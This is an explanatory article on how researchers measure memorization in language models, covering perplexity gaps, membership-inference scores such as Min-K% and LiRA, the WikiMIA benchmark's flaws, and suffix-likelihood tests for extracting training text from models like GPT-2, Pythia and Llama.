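# Behavioural measures of memorization in language models: perplexity gap, suffix likelihood and accuracy on seen examples

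## What does it mean for a language model to memorize text?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to what comes next in those documents. Most of what the model learns is general, such as spelling, grammar, how to count, and facts that thousands of pages repeat. But it can also learn the wording of one web page, or one person's phone number, and reproduce it later for a user who never saw the source.

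In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of memorization. A definition that suits measurement is that a model memorizes a training text when it stores information about that specific text beyond what general knowledge of the language would supply. It is hard to show that the information goes beyond general knowledge, because a model that prints a training text word for word may have stored it, or the text may have been easy to predict.

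### How a model scores a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example model the opening "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. When "all" is added to the opening, the probability of "the" coming next rises to 0.77.

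Those numbers are enough to score the continuation "all the". Its probability is the product of the two steps. Since such products become tiny for long texts, researchers usually work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability, and which adds up from token to token:

- probability: 0.44 × 0.77 = 0.34
- summed NLL: −ln 0.44 − ln 0.77 = 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08
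- average NLL per token: 1.08 / 2 = 0.54
- perplexity: e^0.54 = 1.72

Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL. A value of 1.72 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens at each step. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* describes perplexity as how "surprised" the model is by the text, a common shorthand. A published NLL may be a sum or an average, and the difference matters because a sum grows with every token, so a long text can have a high NLL even if each token was easy to predict.

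The program uses the same probabilities to generate text. It can draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, in which case the textbook's model would write "the" after the opening about a third of the time. Or it can take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same continuation each time.

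### Three correct continuations

Suppose we give a model the openings of three texts from its training data, and greedy decoding continues each one correctly.

The first text is a counting sequence. Given "1, 2, 3, 4", the model continues to 100. The second is a famous quotation from Oscar Wilde. Given "We are all in the gutter, but", the model adds "some of us are looking at the stars". The third is a web page containing an order reference. After the words "order reference", the model outputs k7q2x9mf4tz81vbn3wd6, a randomly generated string of twenty characters.

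The three completions score the same on an exact-match test, but they differ greatly as evidence of what the model has stored. Any competent model would continue the counting sequence, even if it had never been trained on that list. The quotation cannot be derived from a rule, so the model must have learned its wording in training, but it appears on so many pages that a correct ending is almost no evidence of whether any given page was in the data.

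The identifier, by contrast, is hard to predict without having seen it. Suppose each character is one token, with 26 letters and 10 digits to choose from. A model that had learned only the format would give each correct character a probability of 1/36. Its perplexity on the string would be 36, its summed NLL 71.7, and its chance of producing the whole string about 1 in 10^31. If the trained model instead gives each correct character a probability of 0.9, perplexity falls to 1.1 and summed NLL to 2.1. Greedy decoding would then produce the identifier every time, and random sampling about one time in eight. Fluency cannot account for that difference, so the training data must have contained the string or a copy of it.

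GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, has produced text similar to all three texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied its output in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. GPT-2 repeated the numbers from 1 to 100 with high probability. It reproduced the whole of the MIT licence, a piece of software boilerplate that occurs thousands of times in the training data. It also printed a 128-bit random identifier found in exactly one training document. A string can still occur many times within a single document. The researchers list nine random strings that each appeared in only one document, but between 10 and 311 times within it.

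In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) measured how common each kind is in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They counted a sequence as reproduced if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They called a reproduced sequence recitation if the training data held at least six copies, reconstruction if it followed a repeating or incrementing pattern, and recollection if neither applied. Most reproduced sequences were recitation at every model size, while recollection rose from 4.5% of the total in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. A raw count of reproduced sequences therefore consists mostly of text with many copies in the training data, like the Wilde quotation. The recollected sequences are not all identifiers either, since much of the natural-language text among them is legal or liturgical.

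### Membership, memorization, extraction, contamination and generalization

Discussions of memorization often run these five ideas together, and the three texts help to keep them apart.

A text is a member if the training data contained it and a non-member otherwise. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) also count a text as a member if the data contained a near-copy, because a model trained on a page with one comma moved has still been trained on its content. Anyone with the data could confirm that the three texts are members by searching for them, without running the model.

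Memorization is a property of the model, and a text can be in the training data without being memorized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes, so it could not store most of its training text word for word.

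Morris and colleagues also offer a way to put a number on memorization of a single text. It needs a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge:

memorized bits = log₂ [ max(p_target, p_reference) / p_reference ]

Here p_target and p_reference are the probabilities that the model under study and the reference model assign to the text. For the counting sequence, the two are about equal, so the score is near zero. For the identifier, using the numbers above and a reference model that was not trained on the string, the score is about 100 bits. The score for the quotation depends on the reference model. If that model was also trained on Wilde, it predicts the line too and the score drops towards zero; otherwise the score stays above zero. The researcher's choice of reference model therefore partly determines what counts as general knowledge. Researchers can also use other baselines,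 such as the same model trained without the text (counterfactual memorization) or similar texts that the model never saw (matched controls).

Extraction happens when someone prompts a model and it outputs memorized text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when prompted with k tokens that precede it in the training data. A memorized text can fail this test because the prompt was poor. In the earlier GPT-2 study, the model continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but with the same parameters it continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

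A model can also memorize text that it is very unlikely to produce in practice. Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization across 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A correct output is not always an extraction, because a capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

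Contamination is the membership of test questions in a model's training data. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If those questions or close variants of them were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect recall. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory on language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) say this creates a need to distinguish reasoning from the recall of benchmark material. Contamination does not always inflate scores, though, because a model can train on a question without retaining anything usable from it.

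*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes generalization as using patterns from training data to generate novel outputs. Counting is an example. But a model can apply the same ability to texts that were in its training data. Morris and colleagues imagine a training document that asks for 2^100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later prints those digits may have memorized them or done the arithmetic, and the output is the same either way.

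Predictable text is common enough to distort measurements of memorization. In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues took passages from the Pile, a large public dataset, and gave their openings to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed the next 50 tokens exactly in about 6% of cases, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A similarly sized model that had trained on the Pile did so in 40% of cases. The 6% would have looked like memorization to anyone who tested only the Pile-trained model. The sample deliberately favoured duplicated passages, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary training text.

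### What each measure needs

A behavioural proxy for memorization is a sign of it that researchers compute from a model's outputs or output probabilities. Three are common. The perplexity gap is the model's perplexity on unseen texts minus its perplexity on seen texts. Suffix likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the true continuation of a text (the suffix), given its opening (the prefix). Seen-example accuracy is the share of test questions in the model's training data that it answers correctly. Zhang and Emami (2026) used all three in *Memory Dial* and cautioned that no single metric fully captures memorization.

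The three differ in what they require. The table adds exact continuation, a cruder relative of suffix likelihood that works from generated text alone.

| Measure | Access to the model | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gap | Token probabilities for texts that the researcher supplies | A set of seen texts and a set of unseen ones |
| Suffix likelihood | Token probabilities for the true suffix | The exact wording of the text |
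| Exact continuation | Generated text | The exact wording of the text |
| Seen-example accuracy | Answers to grade | The correct answers, and knowledge of which questions were in training |

Anyone who can download a model can compute all of these measures. For commercial models, the obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned any log probabilities. Those endpoints gave only the 5 to 20 highest values for each token the model generated. These values are a poor substitute for the probability of a text that the researcher supplies, which both likelihood measures need. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface does not offer this probability.

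Access to log probabilities also changes between model versions. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns the top 20, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models and Anthropic has never returned any. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers describe getting them from some GPT-5 versions under some settings. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that two newer Gemini models return none, although an older one did.

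When a model doesn't report word probabilities, they can be estimated by repeated sampling. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) request the next word of a text many times and estimate its probability from how often that word, or one close in meaning, comes back. They limited themselves to ten requests per word on commercial models to control the cost, so a word whose true probability is 1% will usually not appear at all.

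Outsiders measure memorization through a model's behaviour because they often cannot inspect its training data. OpenAI never released GPT-2's dataset, so Carlini and colleagues sent their 1,800 candidate texts to OpenAI, which searched the dataset for them. Some researchers instead split a public benchmark and assume that one part was absent from training, which *PerProb* (2025) calls unverifiable.

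Secrecy about training data also limits these measures, because the perplexity gap and seen-example accuracy both require knowing which texts the model saw. Zhang and Emami knew because they had deliberately put 50 questions from each benchmark into the training data. Someone studying a commercial model usually only suspects that a text was included, and that suspicion is what they want to test.

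## What does a perplexity gap measure?

A perplexity gap is the difference in how well a model predicts two groups of texts, one from its training data and one from outside it. If training on a text has a lasting effect on the model, it should predict the first group better. Calculating the gap is easy, but choosing the second group is much harder, because some texts are easier to predict than others whether or not the model trained on them.

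### Three ways to report the gap

Researchers can report the gap as a difference in perplexity (unseen minus seen), as a ratio of the two perplexities, or as a difference in average NLL per token. The ratio is the exponential of the NLL difference, so those two always rank models in the same order. The perplexity difference can rank them differently, because it also depends on how hard the texts were to begin with. Three invented models show the problem:

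| Model | NLL, seen and unseen | Perplexity, seen and unseen | Perplexity difference | Ratio | NLL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 and 2.3 | 7.39 and 9.97 | 2.58 | 1.35 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 and 1.3 | 2.72 and 3.67 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 and 1.5 | 2.72 and 4.48 | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same NLL advantage on seen text, 0.3 per token, but A's perplexity difference is nearly three times B's. Model C has the largest NLL advantage per token but only the second-largest perplexity difference, after A. The NLL difference is therefore safer for comparing models, or for comparing kinds of text within one model.

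Average perplexity also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose two texts of equal length have NLLs of 1 and 5. Averaging the NLLs first gives 3, which is a perplexity of 20. Averaging the two perplexities gives 76, because the harder text dominates the average.

Readers can also use the link between the two scales to check published figures. *PerProb* proposes perplexity and average log probability as two metrics of memorization, though by its own equations the first is the exponential of minus the second. Its tables do not fit those equations. For GPT-2 and a set of film reviews, one entry gives a perplexity of 252 and an average log probability of −18.56, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 115 million. Averaging over texts cannot explain the mismatch, because the mean of the per-text perplexities would be at least 115 million. Both numbers also fell under a defence called knowledge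 distillation, although one should rise when the other falls. The paper's finding that one defence works better on perplexity and another on log probability therefore has little meaning.

A separate weakness of PerProb is that the differences it measures can come from a change in style rather than from memorization. It compares the text that models generate from the same prompts before and after further training, so it needs no list of seen and unseen texts. However, a model trained on film reviews will write more like a film reviewer even if it has memorized none of them.

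### What the average hides

Suppose a model has an average NLL of 2.3 on each of 100 equally long texts. It then almost memorizes one of them, and the average NLL of that text drops to 0.1. The mean over all 100 texts falls by 2.2 / 100 = 0.022, and perplexity falls from 9.97 to 9.76.

The mean would fall by the same amount if the model improved by 0.022 on every text and could recite none of them. The difference matters for privacy and copyright, but the group average is the same in both cases, so researchers looking for rare recall have to examine the texts one by one.

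### From the group to the single text

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) analysed the simplest method, which is to call a text a member if the model's loss on it is low enough. Loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, and for a language model it is the NLL.

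They tied this rule to overfitting, which they defined as the expected loss on fresh data minus the expected loss on training data. With NLL as the loss, that is the NLL gap. Their test works like a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a training example or a fresh example from the same distribution, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is:

advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

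The attacker's advantage is the share of members correctly called members (the true positive rate) minus the share of non-members wrongly called members (the false positive rate). Yeom and colleagues proved that this advantage depends on the gap, in some cases in direct proportion. They also constructed a training method that barely overfits but produces models from which an attacker can tell exactly which examples were used in training, so a small average gap does not prove that a model has stored nothing.

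Most later work reports the AUC, the area under the curve of true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Even a clear gap between groups can give a poor AUC, because texts differ so much in difficulty. If the NLLs in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.3 between the means gives an AUC of 0.66, and a gap of 0.03 gives 0.52.

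### Correcting for easy text

The loss rule classifies a counting sequence as a member whether or not the model trained on it. Researchers have tried to fix this by replacing the raw NLL with a comparison.

| Method | Score | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | average NLL | nothing |
| zlib | average NLL ÷ size of the text in bits after compression | repetitive text |
| Min-K% | mean log probability of the k% least probable tokens | easy tokens that drown out the informative ones |
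| Min-K%++ | the same mean, with each log probability replaced by (log p − μ) / σ | positions where any token would be improbable |
| Reference model | NLL under the model − NLL under another model | text that any model finds easy |
| LiRA | P(loss, if trained on the text) ÷ P(loss, if not) | the difficulty of each particular text |

Zlib is a file compressor. A text that repeats "I love you" fifty times has a low NLL, but it also compresses to a very small size, so dividing the NLL by the compressed size raises its score and the method no longer classifies it as a member. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma et al., 2025) describes this as a remedy for repeated substrings. Because the NLL is an average and the compressed size is a total, longer texts get lower scores, and a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

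Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The method therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens that the model predicts worst. They tried several values of k on one model and chose 20%.

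But some tokens are improbable even in text the model knows something about. After "Her name is", every first name has a low probability, so a low probability there is weak evidence that the text is new. *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the model's expected log probability at that position from the token's log probability, then divides by the standard deviation. A token then counts as surprising only if it is improbable compared with the model's other options.

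A reference model stands in for general knowledge, as in the first section. Shi and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, replaces the single reference model with many. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran it by training models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models trained on any given text. If those models typically give the text an NLL near 2.1 and the others give it one near 2.3, then a model under test that gives it 2.12 appears to have trained on the text. This method accounts directly for how hard each text is to predict, but it requires training dozens of language models from scratch. Hardly anyone outside a large laboratory could do that for a modern commercial model.

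### A gap without memorization

None of these corrections helps much if the seen and unseen texts differ systematically. Suppose a model finished training in 2022, and someone compares its perplexity on encyclopedia articles from 2016 and from 2023. The later articles mention people and events that are absent from the training data, so their perplexity is higher. The gap would appear even if the developers had left the 2016 articles out of the training data, since thousands of other pages covered the same events. Differences in topic and style can also produce a gap. Standard legal notices usually have lower perplexity than poems, even when the notices were not in the training data.

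WikiMIA, the best-known benchmark in the field, has this flaw. Shi and colleagues built it from 394 Wikipedia articles about events after the start of 2023, which served as non-members, and 394 articles from before 2017, which served as members. The dates made the labels reliable for any model trained in between, but they also made the two sets different kinds of text. On this benchmark, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for plain perplexity.

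Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how much of this success depended on the models. They wrote classifiers that used only the texts, without querying a language model. A rule based on the latest date mentioned in each article identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%. A classifier based on which words occurred identified 94.7%. The best published attack, Min-K%++, identified 43.2% with full access to a model's probabilities. Das and colleagues' classifiers beat the best reported attacks on all eight datasets tested.

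Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They set their threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, and reached an AUC of 0.88. They then applied the threshold to excerpts from 100 other books. For nearly 90 of those books, they classed more than half of the excerpts as training data. But on the benchmark version of that book data, Das and colleagues' word classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 without using GPT-3 at all, so the threshold may partly have been separating older books from newer ones. GPT-3 could still have trained on the 100 books, but the test is weak evidence that it did.

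Choosing texts from closer dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues (2024) found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or a phrase from one conference's template. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) suggests that Min-K% did well on WikiMIA in particular because unseen text contains more outlier words when it comes from a later period, but perhaps not when it comes from the same one.

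The results of Min-K%++ fit that explanation. Zhang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.78 over five models on WikiMIA. On MIMIR, a benchmark that compares the training and held-out portions of the Pile, the method's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for Pythia models of different sizes, and plain loss scored between 0.52 and 0.55.

Even MIMIR is not entirely free of distribution shift. It excludes held-out texts that overlap too much with the training data, and *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering only one side changes that side's distribution. The paper cites a finding that a word classifier can reach an AUC of 0.86 on some of the resulting splits.

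Researchers have known about these problems since 2024 but still test new detectors on WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026) and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) both use it alongside MIMIR. Newer benchmarks are not necessarily better. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied model-free classifiers to several recent benchmarks for text and images and found severe shifts in most.

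A mismatch can also hide a real signal. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same methods on matched and mismatched sets. For mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31, so subtracting a standard allowance for bias would not correct both scores.

### Results from comparable sets

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives a useful test for whether two sets of texts are comparable. Someone who reads only the texts should do no better than chance at saying which set each came from. Randomly assigning texts to the two sets before training meets this condition exactly, but only someone who controls the training can do that.

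Wang and colleagues found a way to approximate random assignment after a model has been trained. Developers shuffle the training data, and some publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For the checkpoint at step 97,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, texts before that point in the shuffled order are members and texts after it are non-members. Classifiers that saw only the texts scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is close to chance, as expected when the groups are split at random.

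The researchers then ran six attacks, including loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above chance.

OLMo-Detect reports more encouraging results. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and matches members to non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. It also excludes any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occur in the training data. A word classifier scored 0.50 on average, so the matching seems to have worked. Averaged over all model sizes and types of data, zlib scored highest at 0.68, plain perplexity scored 0.65, and the more elaborate Min-K%++ scored only 0.56.

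Those averages combine very different results for different types of data. On three sets of purpose-built mathematics problems, the more effective methods averaged 0.86, against 0.59 on everything else. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, zlib reached 0.99 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The number of copies does not explain the difference, since web pages that occurred nine times in the training data were harder to detect than one set of mathematics problems that occurred 1.5 times on average. Mathematics in general does not explain it either, since ordinary web pages and forum posts about mathematics scored about the same as other text. Whatever the cause, membership inference from loss can work very well on some data, including the kind used as benchmarks.

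Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had tried before, to test whether the weak results on ordinary text only show that the attacks are crude. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a web dataset, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When each model was trained for one pass on the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

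So better calibration recovers a weak signal that attacks using less compute miss. The signal grew stronger with repetition. When a model with 140 million parameters trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Morris and colleagues attribute the weak results to the storage limit described in the first section, under which a model can store less about each passage as its training set grows. They measured the loss attack with a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.55 when the training set grew about ninefold. Extending the trend, they predict a score of 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say covers all contemporary language models. This prediction is about the average text, so it allows for exceptions such as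 GSM8K.

### What a gap can support

If the two sets are comparable and the gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, the model has retained something from the seen set. General knowledge of the language cannot explain the gap, because it would help the model equally on both sets.

Even a very small gap can establish this if there are enough texts. With 10,000 texts in each group and a standard deviation of 0.5 between texts, the standard error of the difference is 0.007, so the earlier gap of 0.03 is more than four standard errors from zero. Yet the AUC for telling one member from one non-member is only 0.52. Braun, summarizing earlier research, also reports that membership of a single text is close to undetectable, while combining weak signals over a whole dataset is a much easier problem.

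The gap does not show which texts the model has stored, or whether it could write any of them out. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Extracting even the most promising one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

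The same experiment shows how little a high score says about one text. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack was most confident about, 287 were not in the training data, and that was in a pool where half of all texts were members. Someone checking a random web page against an unknown training set may face much worse odds. If only 1% of the candidate texts were members, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 2.4% for a text in that top group:

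(0.01 × 713) / (0.01 × 713 + 0.99 × 287) = 0.024

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports the same kind of drop. With realistic proportions of members, LiRA's positive predictions on well-regularized models became much less reliable, although its scores still ranked texts usefully. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts, not to identify a small set of certain members from a single run. Chance in training adds to the uncertainty. Hayes and colleagues found that changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data, could flip the verdict on a text.

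A claim about one text needs a much larger effect, or a baseline that does not depend on finding similar texts. The random order reference from the first section has both, because variation in difficulty could not plausibly explain how well the trained model predicted it.

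## What does the likelihood of a suffix measure?

Suffix likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the true continuation of a text (the suffix) given its opening (the prefix). It is measured for each text separately, whereas a perplexity gap describes groups of texts, where averaging can hide a few memorized ones. As with perplexity, a good score may mean only that the text is easy to predict.

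### From prefix to probability

A typical test uses 100 tokens of text and has four steps:

1. Cut the text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Run the model once over all 100 tokens, so that it predicts each token from the true text before it.
3. Look up the probability of the true token at each of the 50 suffix positions.
4. Multiply the 50 probabilities, or add up their negative logarithms.

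With s₁ to s₅₀ as the suffix tokens, the calculation is:

p(suffix | prefix) = p(s₁ | prefix) × p(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × p(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁ … s₄₉)

suffix NLL = −ln p(suffix | prefix)

Because the researcher already has the true text, the model can score every position in a single pass without generating anything, a technique known as teacher forcing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that this takes less time than generating one continuation.

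The same pass also gives the result of the older exact-match test. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly when the true token ranks first at all 50 positions. So exact match depends only on the tokens' ranks, while suffix likelihood depends on their probabilities.

### How greedy matching became the standard test

In their 2020 study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues called a string extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most probable continuation of that length. Searching all possible continuations is infeasible, so they accepted greedy decoding as a substitute.

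Under this definition, a model's extractable strings include ordinary knowledge, such as the zip code for a San Francisco address. Carlini and colleagues therefore also counted the training documents that contain each string, and called a string k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most k of them. The smaller k is, the harder it is to attribute the string to common knowledge.

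OpenAI checked 1,800 generated texts and found more than 600 of them word for word in GPT-2's training data. The model's average loss was only about 10% lower on that data than on unseen text, so the average was a poor indicator of this memorization.

By 2022, capable models with public training data were available, so researchers could take prefixes from the data itself. Carlini and colleagues ran their greedy test on about 500,000 such sequences, with suffixes of about 25 words. They also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and so comes closer to finding the most probable sequence. With 100 candidates, it raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average. Greedy decoding therefore seems a fair substitute for searching for the most probable suffix, although a suffix can appear often in a model's output without being the most probable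 one.

### Two suffixes that trade places

Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in suffix A a probability of 0.9. In suffix B, it gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token 0.45, while a wrong token gets 0.55 at that position.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy match | yes | no |
| Suffix probability | 0.9^50 = 0.005 | 0.99^49 × 0.45 = 0.275 |
| Suffix NLL (summed) | 5.27 | 1.29 |
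| Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 580 | 10 |

Suffix A passes the exact-match test, although sampling from the model would produce it only about once in 194 attempts. Suffix B would appear in more than a quarter of samples, but it fails the test because greedy decoding picks the wrong token at the one uncertain position and cannot revise it.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case like suffix B. Pythia 12B gave each of the first 36 tokens of a training suffix the highest probability, but it gave the 37th only the second highest. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different 37th token, and the rest of its output diverged from the true text. Random sampling produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

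### Counting attempts

The sample counts in the table follow from a short calculation. If a suffix has probability q, one sample misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples have at least a probability p of producing the suffix once or more:

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

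For suffix A, q is 0.00515, so a 95% chance of generating it at least once requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99485), or about 580 samples. This calculation doesn't require any sampling, because one pass through the model gives q. The researchers generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 texts as a check, and the results agreed with the formula.

They deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might accept a stock phrase appearing once in ten attempts but not a phone number, because someone trying to find the number may be able to check each guess.

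Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. When they counted every suffix the model could produce by sampling from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These higher rates are poor estimates of memorization because they include suffixes with tiny probabilities, which a model might assign to text it has never seen.

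The rates at realistic numbers of attempts are more useful. For Pythia 2.8B, the extraction rate reached the greedy rate at about 17 attempts per email with p set at 50%, and at about 169 with p at 99.9%. Both figures correspond to a suffix probability of about 4%. About 1.3% of the emails had a suffix probability at least that high, roughly the same share as greedy decoding extracted. The greedy rate therefore overstates how much memorized text someone will see in one or two attempts and understates how much they will see in hundreds.

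The choice of test can also change which model appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but a lower rate at every number of attempts when the researchers used probabilities.

With enough attempts, a model could produce a suffix by luck. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 unseen emails from a collection for testing spam filters. After 500,000 attempts with p at 90%, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 4.4% for the Enron emails. The two collections contain different kinds of email, but the mismatch would have to be large to explain a fifteenfold difference.

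### Measuring a whole book

Average rates over random passages are a poor guide to how much of a particular work a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 whole books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

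One study moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* alone gives about 27,000 windows. A suffix counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1% when sampling from the top 40 tokens. That corresponds to a summed NLL of at most 6.9, or a geometric mean probability of at least 87% per token.

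With a threshold of 0.1%, probabilistic extraction can miss a suffix that greedy decoding finds, although Cooper and colleagues write that it never does. If each of a suffix's 50 tokens is ranked first with a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding produces the suffix, but the probability of the whole suffix is only 0.0014%.

Most models had memorized little of most books. On random passages from Books3, even Llama 3.1 70B passed the threshold only about 0.6% of the time. But in the first Harry Potter novel, the suffixes that passed the threshold covered about 96% of the text. Coverage was still 91% with a threshold of 1%, and 43% with a threshold of 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4% for every model at a threshold of 1%.

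Coverage tends to be high because each character falls within many overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes. It also does not measure whether the passages can be joined together. The passages from Harry Potter could be. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole novel under beam search, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers' program had to supply the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

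The researchers also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, no suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability as high as 1 in 10^15. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is a trillion times higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the matches in ordinary prose.

A match may still come from a source other than the book under test. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it passed the threshold in four small areas of an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All four contain famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably memorized from other sources.

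### Allowing small differences

An exact-match rule rejects a continuation that differs from the original by one space. In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues found that the model failed to reproduce some sequences that occurred thousands of times in the training data. Many of its completions differed from the original only in unimportant characters.

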